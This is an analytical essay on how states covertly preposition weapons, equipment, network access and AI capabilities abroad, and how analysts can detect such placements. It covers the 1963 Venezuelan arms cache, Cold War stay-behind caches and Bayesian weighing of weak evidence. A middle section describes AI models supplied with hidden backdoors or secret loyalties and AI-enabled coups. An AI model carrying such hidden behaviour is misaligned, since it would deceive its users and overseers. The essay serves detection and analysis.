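# Detecting covert prepositioning of weapons, access and AI capabilities by states

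## What covert prepositioning is, and what its AI forms would be

Covert prepositioning means secretly placing a capability in another country before it is needed, for later use by or for a faction there. The capability can be a stock of rifles, like the cache found in Venezuela in 1963, communications equipment such as Starlink satellite terminals, or a hidden way into a computer network. In principle it could also be artificial intelligence (AI): chips, an account with a model provider, a copy of a model, or a complete system. Prepositioning of arms, equipment and network access is documented, but the AI forms are largely inferred from that history and from how the technology works.

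The definition has three parts. An outside state, the sponsor, supplies the capability. A local faction, which may be a party, an armed group, a military unit or one part of a government, stands to benefit. The capability is in place before it is used, perhaps years before.

Secrecy distinguishes covert prepositioning from open military aid, where the supplier signs an agreement and the deliveries appear in budgets. Spying is also secret, but its aim is to collect information rather than to put a capability in place. US law separates the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2022), a guide for members of Congress, notes that the legal definition of covert action excludes activity whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence. The distinction is less clear in computer networks, where the same hidden access can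 be used to collect information or to put a capability in place.

Covert prepositioning takes place before a crisis, so secretly supplying a war already under way does not count. *A Matter of Trust* (Warner, 2019), an article in the CIA's journal, summarises the political scientist Austin Carson's work on Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. In those wars, outside powers armed combatants, or even fought each other, while ostensibly hiding their part. The rival powers knew about this involvement and chose not to publicise it, which limited the pressure to escalate. Covert prepositioning differs because, if it works, the other side does not know about it.

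The closest official description of the practice comes from the US Senate's intelligence committee, which in 1990 listed "the caching of communications equipment or weapons" inside a target country as routine support to military operations, along with buying property and storing vehicles through people who did not know what they were for. The support counted as routine only if American agencies were acting alone and the United States intended to acknowledge the operation as a whole. Once Americans secretly recruited or trained foreign nationals to take part, the committee regarded the support as more than routine, and it required written presidential authorisation and a report to the committee. The Pentagon classes such work as "operational preparation of the environment" and does not treat it as covert action. The same cache can therefore fall under different rules depending on who will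 use it. The committee reasoned that enlisting local people is already an attempt to influence events in the country, even if the military operation never happens. That reasoning fits covert prepositioning well, since a local faction is part of its definition.

### Covert and clandestine

"Covert" and "clandestine" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech, but specialists use "covert" for operations that hide who is behind them and "clandestine" for operations that hide that they are happening. In Warner's account, people can see the effects of a covert action but not its true sponsor, while a clandestine activity conceals both cause and effect.

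A placement usually needs both kinds of concealment, one after the other. While the weapons are in the cellar, the operation is clandestine, and it fails if anyone finds them. Once the faction uses them, the effect is public, and the sponsor relies on plausible deniability, the ability to deny its role without being proved wrong. Investigators may therefore find a placement and still be unable to attribute it to a state.

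Warner also argues that covert action has to stay small, because it must remain deniable for a crucial period and operations that grow large stop being secret. For most covert actions, that period ends when the mission does. For a prepositioned capability, it also includes the whole time in storage, so the pressure to stay small should be stronger. Warner thinks cyberspace may be loosening the limit, because states can now run deniable operations cheaply against very large numbers of people. Whether AI loosens it further depends on what the sponsor places, since a file can be copied without the operation growing much, but a hall of servers is hard to keep small.

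### Five stages

A placement passes through five stages. The sponsor acquires the capability, moves it, holds it in place and hands it over, and then someone activates it. The traces in the table are inferred from what each stage requires, not counted from known cases, and a given placement may leave few of them.

| Stage | What happens | Traces it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | The sponsor buys, builds, diverts or steals the capability | Purchase and export records, serial numbers, gaps in stock |
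| Moved | The capability crosses the border, as freight or as data | Customs and shipping papers, payments to carriers, satellite images, unusual network transfers |
| Held | It waits, hidden or passed off as something ordinary | A site with rent, guards and maintenance; electricity use; for an account, regular payments |
| Handed over | The faction gains control | Meetings, training, messages, passwords, people who talk |
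| Activated | The faction, or the sponsor on its behalf, uses it | The effect itself, captured equipment, network traffic, a provider's logs |

The stages can come in a different order. For example, a faction that looks after its own store takes control before the holding stage. Holding is probably the longest and least active stage in most cases, so an investigator who missed the shipment may wait a long time for the next sign. Activation is the hardest stage to hide, but by then finding what was prepositioned no longer prevents its use.

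### Where existing records would put AI

Researchers already keep systematic records of outside help to warring parties. The best known come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) at Uppsala University in Sweden. Meier (2022), in the *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD) Codebook*, defines external support as militarily relevant assistance that an outside party gives to a warring party with the intent to help it in that conflict. The dataset sorts such support into ten kinds:

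- troops
- access to the supporter's military infrastructure, or joint operations
- weapons
- materiel and logistics
- training and expertise
- funding
- intelligence
- access to territory
- other support
- support of unknown type

AI has no category of its own. A coder would probably classify a secret shipment of AI chips as materiel, which already includes radar, communications equipment and surveillance drones. Use of a model running on the sponsor's military computers looks more like access to infrastructure, the category that covers the use of satellites. Lessons in running the model would count as training. Some other AI support would fall under "other support", the category for material help that fits nowhere else, where it would be hard to identify later.

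The dataset's coverage is a bigger problem than the missing label. It includes a conflict only in years with at least 25 battle-related deaths, and Meier warns that much support comes before or after those years, for which the records are incomplete. Prepositioning happens before a crisis, so it falls in that gap. The dataset also excludes help from private businesses. Companies make most of the world's AI chips and models, so a coder would have to show that a state was behind a company's help before recording it. The data treat a government as a single recipient, so they would not show that a gift went to one particular ministry.

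*External support in armed conflicts* (Meier, Karlén and colleagues, 2023) uses the data to show that the number of outside supporters has risen dramatically, that a larger share of interventions now favours governments, and that direct military intervention has become the main form of support. These findings concern fighting that had already started. They also stop in 2017, and in 2026 the UCDP download page still listed the dataset's coverage as 1975–2017, so the dataset does not cover the period in which advanced AI became worth giving to anyone.

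### Four forms an AI placement could take

A trained AI model is stored as a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Producing the weights is called training, and for the most capable models it takes very large amounts of compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them. Running the finished model is called inference, and it takes far less compute per user. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Most users have only hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to the provider's computers and get the outputs back.

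These facts suggest four forms, which differ in whether the sponsor can take the capability back and whether there is a physical object to find. Claims about how each would behave rest mostly on reasoning, since there are no confirmed placements to check them against.

**Chips or a small data centre.** This is the form closest to an arms cache. A faction that wanted to run a model but not train one could make do with a modest number of servers. The equipment has serial numbers, takes up space, draws electricity and gives off heat, so all five stages in the table apply. Withdrawal is awkward because the sponsor would have to send someone to recover the chips, though it can stop supplying spare parts and software updates, and may be able to switch the machines off if it kept remote control of them.

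With **hosted access**, the sponsor gives the faction an account, or a private connection to a model running in the sponsor's own country. The faction needs no equipment beyond an ordinary computer, so a search of the building may turn up only a password. Whoever runs the servers can easily withdraw access at once, but that may be a company that knows nothing about the arrangement. Such companies do find hidden users. The Korea Times' *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026) covers a report in which Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 customer requests to it in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. This is Anthropic's account of a competitor, and the alleged motive was commercial, but it suggests that large-scale use leaves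 a pattern in a provider's records. A faction with a handful of accounts would leave a much fainter one.

**A copy of model weights.** A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Once the faction has the file, it can copy it, and the sponsor has no dependable way to get every copy back. Investigators would do better to search for the hardware than for the drive, because the weights do nothing until someone loads them onto enough suitable chips. If the faction already has such chips for ordinary work, investigators have very little to look for.

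A state often has no reason to smuggle weights. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports that Chinese developers release language models that anyone can take and modify, and that Russia's Sberbank has publicly offered Russian models to countries in the Global South. Such supply is open, and the faction's rivals can use a published model too. A secret transfer makes sense mainly for a model that is not public, or for a version adapted to a task the faction would rather not disclose.

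**A supplied system with hidden behaviour.** The system can be openly bought and installed, with its paperwork in order, while the supplier conceals how it behaves. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of model that tend to be grouped together as "compromised". A model with a systematic bias always leans the same way, for instance towards one party's politics, and Banerjee and Aarne think ordinary evaluation catches this fairly easily. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a trigger known to whoever planted it. A model with a secret loyalty would pursue its hidden master's interests across many situations without any trigger. They consider backdoors already feasible and secret loyalties beyond current models, though possibly not for long.

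Searching the premises does not help here because everyone already knows where the machine is. A sponsor that wants to withdraw can choose not to use the trigger, but it can remove the behaviour from a copy on someone else's computers only if it still supplies the updates.

The literature on this fourth form mostly concerns other beneficiaries. *AI Integrity* opens with an explicitly hypothetical scenario in which Chinese intelligence corrupts an American coding model so that China can attack American systems. The scenario includes a sponsor and early placement, but no local faction. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how a small group might use AI to seize power, and lists both secret loyalties and exclusive access to advanced systems among the dangers, but it focuses mainly on domestic actors. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) acknowledges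 that foreign adversaries might introduce secret loyalties, but says the greatest risk comes from leaders inside AI projects. A foreign state that plants a loyalty to benefit a local ally combines foreign sponsorship with a local faction, and neither *AI Integrity* nor *AI-Enabled Coups* treats that combination as the main danger.

### Contested AI deployments

AI placed for one side may become a contested AI deployment, which is an AI system, or the hardware it runs on, whose control or use is disputed between factions or states. The following example is invented.

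After a disputed election, two parties share power, with one running the interior ministry and the other the defence ministry. A neighbouring state that prefers the first party obtains a model that can sort and summarise large volumes of intercepted phone calls, and sends a copy across the border with a technician. For eight months the model sits on servers that the interior ministry bought for its payroll. The minister's staff learn to use it and receive the passwords. When the coalition breaks down, they use it against the defence ministry's officers. The defence ministry finds out and demands the servers as state property. The interior ministry replies that it accepted routine technical help from a friendly country, and the neighbour does not comment.

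This case has all five stages, along with the sponsor, the faction and the early placement. The interior ministry's reply still has some basis, because the ministry is a lawful part of the government and ministries do accept foreign software. It is covert prepositioning because the sponsor and one ministry hid the arrangement from the rest of the government to gain an advantage over it later. An outsider who saw only the servers and the software could not tell whether this had happened. Factions can also fight over a deployment that was never secret, such as a data centre that their government bought openly.

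### Has anyone done it?

One limited search of news coverage found no publicly documented case of a state placing AI capability in another country, in advance, for a faction there. The practice may still exist, because a single search can easily miss a case, particularly one reported locally or described in other words, and a successful placement would not be in the news. Until a case is found, claims about the practice have to rest on analogy.

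The closest reported cases each lack an element of covert prepositioning. Anthropic said, according to The Korea Times, that it had shut down state-sponsored surveillance operations originating in China, Iran and west Africa between January and July 2026. In one, a contractor for Mali's national security authorities had used Claude to design software for gathering intelligence. In these operations, states or their contractors used a commercial service for their own purposes, and no outside sponsor had put it there for them. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, which relays a New York Times investigation, describes groups in China, Iran and Israel that used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media. Those groups ran the bots themselves, and nobody had stored a capability abroad for a local ally to use.

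## How hidden arms and equipment have been found or missed

The best documented case of hidden arms or equipment is from Venezuela, where the authorities recovered about three tons of weapons from a beach in November 1963. Earlier that year, CIA staff had judged such deliveries unlikely. Fifteen governments later voted to sanction Cuba over the find, and a former CIA officer wrote that he had suspected the agency of staging it.

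### The Venezuelan cache of 1963

In 1963, Venezuela's elected president, Rómulo Betancourt, faced a left-wing insurgency whose armed wing was the Armed Forces of National Liberation (FALN). Its members looked to Fidel Castro's Cuba for support, and rumours of Cuban guns were common. They set out to wreck the presidential election due on 1 December.

The CIA's *Alleged Cuban Arms Shipments to Venezuela via British Guiana* (16 February 1963) reported that analysts could not confirm any of the rumours they had checked. Two Cuban seamen who had just defected in Canada claimed that a Cuban merchant ship was carrying Czech guns for Venezuelan revolutionaries. Guianese officials searched every Cuban vessel in Georgetown harbour and found nothing, though the analysts thought the inspections could be evaded and noted that nobody patrolled the coast. Nobody had detected a weapon in Venezuela that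 could be traced to Castro. The analysts reported a general belief that Cuba avoided shipping arms because it wanted insurgents to sustain themselves, but added that it might make an exception if it thought the time was right to overthrow Betancourt.

The CIA's *Alleged Delivery of Weapons from Cuba to Various Latin American Insurgent Groups* (1963), a staff draft of 1 March, was more categorical. It judged all the reports received so far "probably false" and expected future ones to be false as well. It argued that insurgents do not need bulk shipments from abroad because they buy weapons locally or, more often, take them from government forces, first from single policemen and soldiers and later from groups. It cited Laos, Vietnam, Colombia, Algeria and Ireland. Cuban instructors taught the same doctrine and trained recruits on the weapons their own country's army carried, so Argentines practised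 with German-made arms.

Analysts kept much of this reasoning after the discovery. The CIA's *Cuban Subversion in Latin America Since July 1963* (June 1964) still counted the Venezuelan cache as the only case with "incontrovertible proof" of Cuban complicity in supplying arms, and it attributed much of the region's arms traffic to long-established smuggling. The March staff may therefore have been right about every report they had, but they were wrong to extend that judgment to future reports. What insurgents usually do is evidence about base rates, and so a good reason to doubt a thin report. But it cannot rule out a sponsor breaking its own habit once, a possibility the February analysts had allowed for.

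By October the Americans were receiving vaguer warnings, which Miller (2012) describes in *Precarious Paths to Freedom*, a history of the American partnership with Venezuela. Japanese diplomats in Havana told the Americans that Cuban officers had spoken of units training for infiltration and sabotage, and of FALN leaders travelling constantly to Cuba. A few days later the American embassy in Paris relayed the French ambassador's view that Castro had decided to export revolution and that Venezuela mattered most to him. In Miller's account, neither warning identified a particular shipment.

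**How the cache was found** is less certain than the rest of the story because accounts conflict. According to Miller, a National Guard patrol on the Paraguaná Peninsula found four armed men and women near a large motorboat on 2 November, arrested them and then uncovered the weapons. The CIA's *Daily Summary* (1963) for 29 November dates the find to 1 November. Joseph B. Smith, a CIA officer then in Buenos Aires, heard from a colleague that local fishermen had found the cache by chance. A newsreel catalogued by Footage Farm as *Organisation of American States re Cuban Intervention in Venezuela* (1963) shows a man on the beach pointing to where he had found the buried guns.

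Richard Helms, a deputy director of the CIA at the time, later wrote that an agent had told the CIA in advance that Castro's men were about to land some three tons of arms. JFK Facts' *November 19, 1963* reproduces the passage from his memoir. His version could be partly reconciled with the account of a chance find if the patrol was acting on a tip and the authorities called it luck to protect the agent. But Helms's memoir appeared almost forty years later, and the CIA's analysts did not write as if they had such a source. On 29 November they still treated delivery by sea as Venezuela's assumption, supported only by clandestine reports that Cuban fishing vessels had carried weapons to South America in late October. They may not have been cleared to know about the agent. It therefore remains unclear whether a search, a chance find or an informant exposed the cache. It is clearer that the discovery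 came after someone had moved the weapons into the country and before the FALN had used them.

The investigators then had to establish where the weapons came from. The serial numbers and emblems were partly erased. The newsreel's catalogue entry mentions a test that revealed a Cuban manufacturer's mark, but the rifles were Belgian, so the mark was more likely the Cuban coat of arms, which members of the later investigating committee said they had seen on the weapons. Shipping history gave a firmer link to Cuba, since the light automatic rifles and submachine guns were, according to the CIA's summary, among those that Belgium had sent there in 1959 and 1960. The mortars, bazookas, recoilless rifles and ammunition were American-made and so less useful for identifying the sender. Communist papers that Venezuelan police had seized earlier in November indicated that the equipment was meant for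 the FALN.

The New York Times had run the headline *Arms Cache in Venezuela Called Foreign in Origin* (1963) by 7 November, but the Venezuelan government did not announce a Cuban origin until 28 November, three days before the election. On 12 November, according to *ARRB vs FRUS Part 4 Smoking Gun* (2023), a blog post on the declassified files, someone at a White House meeting, probably President Kennedy, said the Defense Department should concentrate on catching Castro "red-handed" delivering arms. A week later Helms showed Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, a Belgian rifle from the cache. In the State Department's *Telegram 446 to Caracas, November 21*, officials welcomed Betancourt's plan to brief Latin American diplomats and told the embassy to press him to give the evidence to the Organization of American States (OAS). Havana radio immediately denied Venezuela's charge and called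 it a campaign by Betancourt. The election went ahead, with a turnout above 90 per cent.

The OAS council set up an investigating committee on 3 December. The committee visited Venezuela and heard secret testimony from the foreign minister, Marcos Falcón Briceño. Part of it leaked within days to the Associated Press, and the Washington Star ran the AP report as *Arms Cache Discovery Frustrated Cuban Plot* (1964). He described one plot, led by a former colonel, to attack communications and military posts across the country, and another to take over Caracas. Miller adds that Falcón Briceño called the discovery a stroke of luck. The New York Times printed the *O.A.S. Committee's Conclusions on Cuba* (1964) on 25 February.

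On 26 July 1964 the foreign ministers found that Cuba had sponsored subversion in Venezuela and that this amounted to intervention and aggression. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting, they called on member governments to end diplomatic relations with Cuba, stop trade except in food and medical supplies, and suspend sea transport except for humanitarian needs. The vote was 15 to 4. The votes against came from Bolivia, Chile, Mexico and Uruguay, the only members that still had diplomatic relations with Havana. The result therefore reflected governments' willingness to break with Cuba at least as much as their belief in the evidence.

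If the ministers were right, the case meets every part of the definition, because Cuba was the sponsor, the FALN was the faction, and the weapons were in place before anyone used them. However, the insurgency had been going on for well over a year, so the cache was prepared for escalating an existing conflict rather than starting one.

### The claim that the CIA planted it

Doubt about the official account comes mainly from Smith's memoir, *Portrait of a Cold Warrior*. *JFK and the Venezuelan Arms Cache* (Kelly, 2014) reprints the relevant pages. Smith writes that a senior colleague, whom he calls Herb, came to Buenos Aires shortly before Christmas 1963 to explain how important the cache was to the campaign against Castro. Herb was especially pleased with a prisoner in Caracas who had confessed that maps from his flat marked where the insurgents would use these weapons.

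Smith, who had once run the CIA's Venezuelan desk, remembered the maps. His office had received them long before the cache was found but could not make sense of them. Herb confirmed they were the same maps. After the discovery, an assistant at headquarters had reexamined the old material, and the CIA had sent her work to Caracas for the police to use when questioning suspects. Smith put little trust in a confession obtained that way. He asked how "we" had got the arms onto the beach, and Herb replied that of course the CIA had not put them there.

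Smith's recollection weakens the claim that the weapons were meant for a particular attack on Caracas. Part of the evidence for that plan predated the discovery, and the CIA had helped prepare the questioning that connected the two. Smith offered only suspicion about the origin of the rifles. He had not been to the beach, and he was relying on a colleague, Herb, who got at least one important date wrong. Herb said that news of the discovery had reached Washington the day before Kennedy left for Texas, which would be 20 November, but the press had reported the find by 7 November and White House officials had discussed it on 12 November.

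Smith's judgement of Cuban involvement elsewhere is also open to question. In March 1964 he told Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the CIA's Western Hemisphere division, that there was not "a shred of evidence" of Cuban support for guerrillas arrested in northern Argentina. By June CIA analysts were writing that some of those prisoners had trained in Cuba. The analysts were hardly neutral, and FitzGerald's reply to Smith is better evidence for the sceptics. In it he wondered whether "somebody important" in Argentina might simply say he thought Castro was helping. An official who thinks that way might well exaggerate a weak case, but planting three tons of weapons would be a much larger step.

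Kelly writes that the CIA "probably" planted the cache. He notes that the agency's Miami station was landing arms on Cuban beaches at the time, and that the discovery gave Washington what it wanted. These points bear on means and motive, but neither connects the CIA to this beach. In an online exchange, Johnston (2019) said there was "absolutely no evidence" for Smith's suspicion.

The declassified papers from early 1964 suggest that officials exploited a discovery they believed to be real. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) describes a closed meeting on 21 February at which FitzGerald told Robert Kennedy and others that the shipment departed from Castro's usual practice and that Castro was unlikely to send arms again. The group agreed that the "noise-level" about the cache should be high in Latin America and low in the United States. It also watched an American propaganda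 film on the subject, which most of those present found very convincing. Three days later, National Security Council aide Chase (1964) wrote in *OAS Action on Venezuelan Arms Cache* that the discovery was an "excellent opportunity" to isolate Cuba further. He also thought more large shipments were unlikely.

If the CIA planted the weapons, FitzGerald deceived the late president's brother in a private meeting. Nobody has produced an order, a payment or a participant to support this, though it is possible. The record has gaps. According to *ARRB vs FRUS Part 4 Smoking Gun*, the CIA has never fully released its director's notes of two conversations with President Johnson, on 28 and 30 November 1963, at least one of which was about Cuba.

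The chain of custody is weak. The Belgian shipments place the rifles in Cuba in 1959 or 1960, and weapons can change hands many times in three years. Herb told Smith that the Canadian authorities had proof that a Canadian firm had sold a small aluminium boat, later found hidden with the arms, to Cuba's Agrarian Reform Institute only a month before the discovery. If true, this would narrow the gap considerably, because a recent purchase by a Cuban state body is much harder to explain away than old army stock. But Smith found the detail suspiciously neat, and his memoir gives it second-hand. Overall, a Cuban shipment is by far the most likely explanation. The evidence is strong on where the rifles had been, weaker on how they reached the beach, and weakest on the plan for Caracas.

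### Stay-behind caches in Europe

In the Venezuelan case, the discovery came soon after the landing, if the reports of shipments in late October were right. In Europe, Cold War caches stayed hidden for decades. After 1945, several Western governments, with American and British help, recruited people to remain behind the front and resist a possible Soviet occupation. The governments hid weapons, explosives and radios for these "stay-behind" networks.

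Italy's Gladio network became public in October 1990, when Prime Minister Giulio Andreotti acknowledged it. An investigating magistrate, Felice Casson, had found traces of it in the archives of Italian military intelligence. The service had buried 139 caches. Police had come across one near Aurisina, in the north-east, in 1972, and the service then dug up most of the others without telling the public their purpose. In Norway, police searching a shipowner's property for illegal alcohol in 1978 found a weapons store.

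These networks only partly fit the definition. Foreign services helped equip them long before any use, but the host state's own secret service was usually a partner. The services kept the networks secret from parliament, the public and the expected occupier. The equipment was meant for a resistance movement that would form only if the country fell.

Austria is a closer match. American forces buried weapons there in the early 1950s, while they occupied part of the country, for Austrians to use against a Soviet takeover. The Austrians began to look for them because the United States told their government about 79 such caches in January 1996, four decades later.

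The Soviet Union hid equipment in Western Europe as well. Vasili Mitrokhin, an archivist for the KGB, the Soviet security service, brought his notes to Britain in 1992. They included the locations of buried radio sets, some of which Belgian and Swiss authorities dug up in the late 1990s. The KGB had meant the radios for its own agents rather than a local faction, but much as in Austria, searches succeeded only after somebody who knew the locations disclosed them. An informant can also reveal a store that is still meant for use. CIA analysts reported that in August 1963 a member of the Bolivian Communist Party led police to a cache intended for guerrillas in Peru.

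### Recent cases in Iran and Russia

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with drones launched from inside Russia. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the operation used 117 drones and took more than eighteen months to prepare. On 13 June Israel opened its attack on Iran partly with drones and guided weapons that its foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, had hidden in the country. Israeli officials said so the same day and released footage.

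Both targets had strong reason to be watchful. Russia had been at war with Ukraine for more than three years, and Iran had been exchanging threats and strikes with Israel. Neither stopped the weapons before the attack began. The two operations show that a sponsor can bring equipment into a hostile state and keep it there unnoticed long enough to use it.

The Israeli and Ukrainian operations are weaker evidence about covert prepositioning as a whole, because neither supplied weapons to a local faction. Both states kept control of the weapons and used them in their own attacks. Because no party or militia was involved, there were probably fewer chances for someone to talk. The Ukrainian operation also took place during a war already under way.

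According to press reports in early 2026, the United States secretly sent about 6,000 Starlink satellite internet terminals into Iran, where the authorities had been cutting off communications during unrest. Local opponents of the government could use them to stay in contact with each other and the outside world. This meets the requirement of a foreign sponsor and, loosely, of a favoured side, although thousands of scattered users are not a faction in the sense that the FALN was. Most of the shipment was covert supply rather than prepositioning, because the terminals came largely during the crisis. The scale of the programme became public through the press reports, not through an Iranian seizure.

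Reports in March 2026 that the United States was arming Iranian Kurdish groups, or preparing to, would fit better in one respect, because those groups are organised factions with armed members. But the reports are disputed, and they too concern a crisis that had already begun. Even an accurate report of a plan would not show that any weapons had arrived. The case therefore cannot yet be counted as a known placement.

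### Which cases become known

The table shows what exposed each of the main cases and which stage it had reached by then: acquisition, movement, holding, handover or activation.

| Case | What revealed it | Stage when revealed | Fit with the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, 1963 | A patrol or local people, perhaps after a tip | Moved or newly held | Full, if the OAS finding is right |
| Italian stay-behind caches | One chance find in 1972; archives and the prime minister in 1990 | Held; most already withdrawn by 1990 | Partial: the host's own service took part |
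| American caches in Austria | The sponsor's admission in 1996 | Held | Close, but for a resistance that did not yet exist |
| Ukrainian drones in Russia, 2025 | Use, then the sponsor's own account | Activated | Partial: no faction, and war already under way |
| Israeli weapons in Iran, 2025 | Use, then the sponsor's own account | Activated | Partial: no faction |
| Starlink terminals in Iran, 2026 | Press reports | Moved; probably handed over in part | Partial: largely supplied during the crisis |
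| Kurdish groups in Iran, 2026 | Disputed press reports | Unknown | Unproven, and late |

Investigators found none of these stores by searching for long-hidden caches. Chance played a part in the discoveries in Italy and Norway, and perhaps in Venezuela. The other stores came to light through people who already knew about them, or through the attack they were meant for. The table is not a fair sample, so it doesn't show that searching is ineffective. It includes only placements that somebody found, used or confessed to, so it would miss a store that a sponsor quietly removed, or one that the faction never needed and everyone involved kept secret.

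Western European caches are probably overrepresented among known cases, because confessions come disproportionately from countries where magistrates can open archives and former officials can speak. Successful attacks are also overrepresented, because sponsors such as Israel and Ukraine gain prestige by describing them, while cancelled plans go unpublicised. Governments may also keep quiet about what they find, for example to protect an informant or to see who comes to collect it.

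The known cases therefore cannot give a detection rate, because the total number of placements, including those nobody discovered, is unknown. Italy comes unusually close to providing one, because the secret service's own count eventually became public. It had 139 caches, with one well-known accidental discovery before the service began to dig up the rest. That rate is very low, but the state's own secret service was keeping the caches hidden, and a foreign sponsor working against a hostile government could not count on such protection.

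The CIA staff's March 1963 forecast on Venezuela has the same problem. It was proved wrong only because someone found the weapons. If the FALN had abandoned its plans and left the three tons of arms buried on the beach, the forecast would have looked correct.

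## Judging weak evidence of a hidden supply

An analyst who suspects a cache usually has only weak evidence, such as an unexplained delivery, a rumour from a port, or a guarded farm building with no obvious business. Each could have an innocent explanation, so the analyst has to decide how much a few of them together should raise the probability that a cache exists.

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, gives a way to do this. CIA analysts tried it on a past crisis in 1967, and Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, set it out for his colleagues in a form that needs only multiplication:

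revised odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds are the chance that a cache is there divided by the chance that it is not. The prior odds are the odds before the new sign turned up. The likelihood ratio is how often the sign appears at sites with a cache divided by how often it appears at sites without one.

### Combining signs

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1% of suspected sites hold a cache, and that regular night deliveries occur at 80% of the sites with a cache and 5% of those without. The prior odds are 1 to 99, and the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 5, or 16. For a site with regular night deliveries, the odds of a cache rise to 16 to 99, a probability of about 14%.

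Counting sites gives the same answer. Out of 10,000 suspected sites, 100 hold a cache, and 80 of those have night deliveries. Of the 9,900 sites without a cache, 495 also have night deliveries. So although night deliveries are a fairly good sign of a cache, only 80 of the 575 sites that have them hold one.

A second sign of the same quality multiplies the odds by 16 again, to 256 to 99, a probability of about 72%. This holds only if the signs are independent. The second sign must be no more common where the first has appeared, both among sites with a cache and among innocent sites.

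Now suppose the second sign is a newspaper story about night deliveries, and the reporter got it from the neighbour who had already told the analyst. Once the neighbour has talked, the story is equally likely to appear whether or not there is a cache, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 14%. An analyst who counts both will mistake a weak case for a fairly strong one. The CIA team guarded against this by treating several reports of one event as a single piece of evidence. More reports could only make the team more confident that the event had happened.

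Signs can also overlap, so that each adds little to the others, even when they come from different sources. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* gives the example of a large country that has been threatening a small neighbour. By the time its troops move to the border, the analyst already thinks it will either invade or apply extreme pressure short of invasion. The troop movement fits both possibilities about equally well, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The same problem arises with a suspected cache if the most plausible alternative explanation is ordinary smuggling. Night deliveries, a guard and rent paid in cash would all fit a smuggler's store too, so once the analyst has seen one of these signs, the others add little.

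Some reports are invented. The CIA model dealt with this by raising the likelihood ratio to the power of the source's reliability. If the analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the report of night deliveries is true, the ratio falls from 16 to 4 and the probability of a cache is about 4%. This formula is a shortcut, and the choice of formula matters when the evidence is this weak. Averaging the probability of a cache if the report is true (14%) with the probability if it is invented (1%) gives about 7%.

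The reliability figure has to come from the source's record. Zlotnick noticed that analysts who doubted Cuban refugees' reports of missiles often did so because they thought Moscow would never be foolish enough to send any. That reasoning is circular, and the CIA staff who in March 1963 expected future reports of Cuban arms deliveries to be false may have made the same error.

### The test on the Cuban missiles

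The 1967 team went back through the evidence on whether the Soviet Union would ship strategic missiles to Cuba. It set the odds as of January 1962 at 10 to 1 against, because Moscow had never sent such missiles abroad and aerial photographs had not confirmed any of more than 200 earlier reports from agents and refugees.

Most of the later evidence was weak. Signs of friction between Havana and Moscow counted slightly against the missiles, with a ratio of 1 to 1.2 and a reliability of 0.8. A reported boast that Cuba would soon matter as much as NATO's bases around the Soviet Union counted slightly in favour, with a ratio of 1.5 to 1 and a reliability of 0.5. Together these two items change the odds by about 6%. With all the evidence included, the odds were 3 to 1 against the missiles in mid-September and 1 to 1 by the end of the first week of October.

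The September result matched the mistaken estimate that American intelligence had published at the time. The method was better at showing how fast the odds were changing. However, the team already knew the outcome when it chose its figures, and the result depended heavily on the starting odds. The evidence shifted the odds by a factor of ten, so odds that started at 100 to 1 against would still have been 10 to 1 against in October. Zlotnick therefore suggested that an analyst with little evidence should report the size of the shift rather than the final odds, and repeat the calculation with different figures.

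A later CIA paper, *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, also expressed reservations about where the method applied and described its Middle East study as less satisfying than two others.

The arithmetic is still worth doing because people combine evidence badly by intuition. Zlotnick describes experiments at the University of Michigan in which volunteers judged how strongly each event in a scenario pointed to war. When those judgments together implied odds of 19 to 1 in favour of war, the volunteers typically estimated 2 to 1.

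### Five chances of discovery

A sponsor has to get through all five stages of a placement, from acquisition to activation, without being discovered. If the chance of discovery is 20% at each stage, the chance of getting through all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the overall chance of discovery is about 67%. Discovery at activation usually comes too late, and the chance of discovery during the first four stages is about 59%.

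These figures hold only if the five chances of discovery are independent, which secrecy makes unlikely. The same few people, couriers and cover company may serve the whole operation, so a team careful enough to avoid notice at the border will probably be careful in storage too. Suppose that half of all operations are careless, with a 40% chance of discovery at each stage, and half are so disciplined that nobody ever finds them. The average chance at each stage is still 20%, but the overall chance of discovery drops to 46%. If a single fact, such as whether the operation contains an informant, settles the outcome at every stage, the overall chance is only 20%.

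The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, offers a numerical example. The aircraft carried two flight recorders, each with an underwater beacon. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, estimated that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash and that a ship within range had a 90% chance of detecting a working one. If the beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of detecting at least one was 92%. If they were close enough to survive or fail together, it was 72%. Later tests suggested that both had failed.

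Adding up the chances of detection at each stage is also wrong when the sponsor can choose between routes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that someone who needs to get past only one of several treaty checks will pick the weakest, so the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the weakest check. For example, guarding three ports well adds little to the chance of detection if the sponsor can use a fourth that nobody watches.

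### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds nothing is evidence against a cache. Suppose an analyst gives a site a 10% chance of holding a cache and sends a team that would find one 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 such sites, 100 hold a cache, and the team finds 70 and misses 30. It also finds nothing at the 900 sites without one. A cache was missed in 30 of the 930 empty searches, so the probability that a site holds a cache after an empty search is about 3%.

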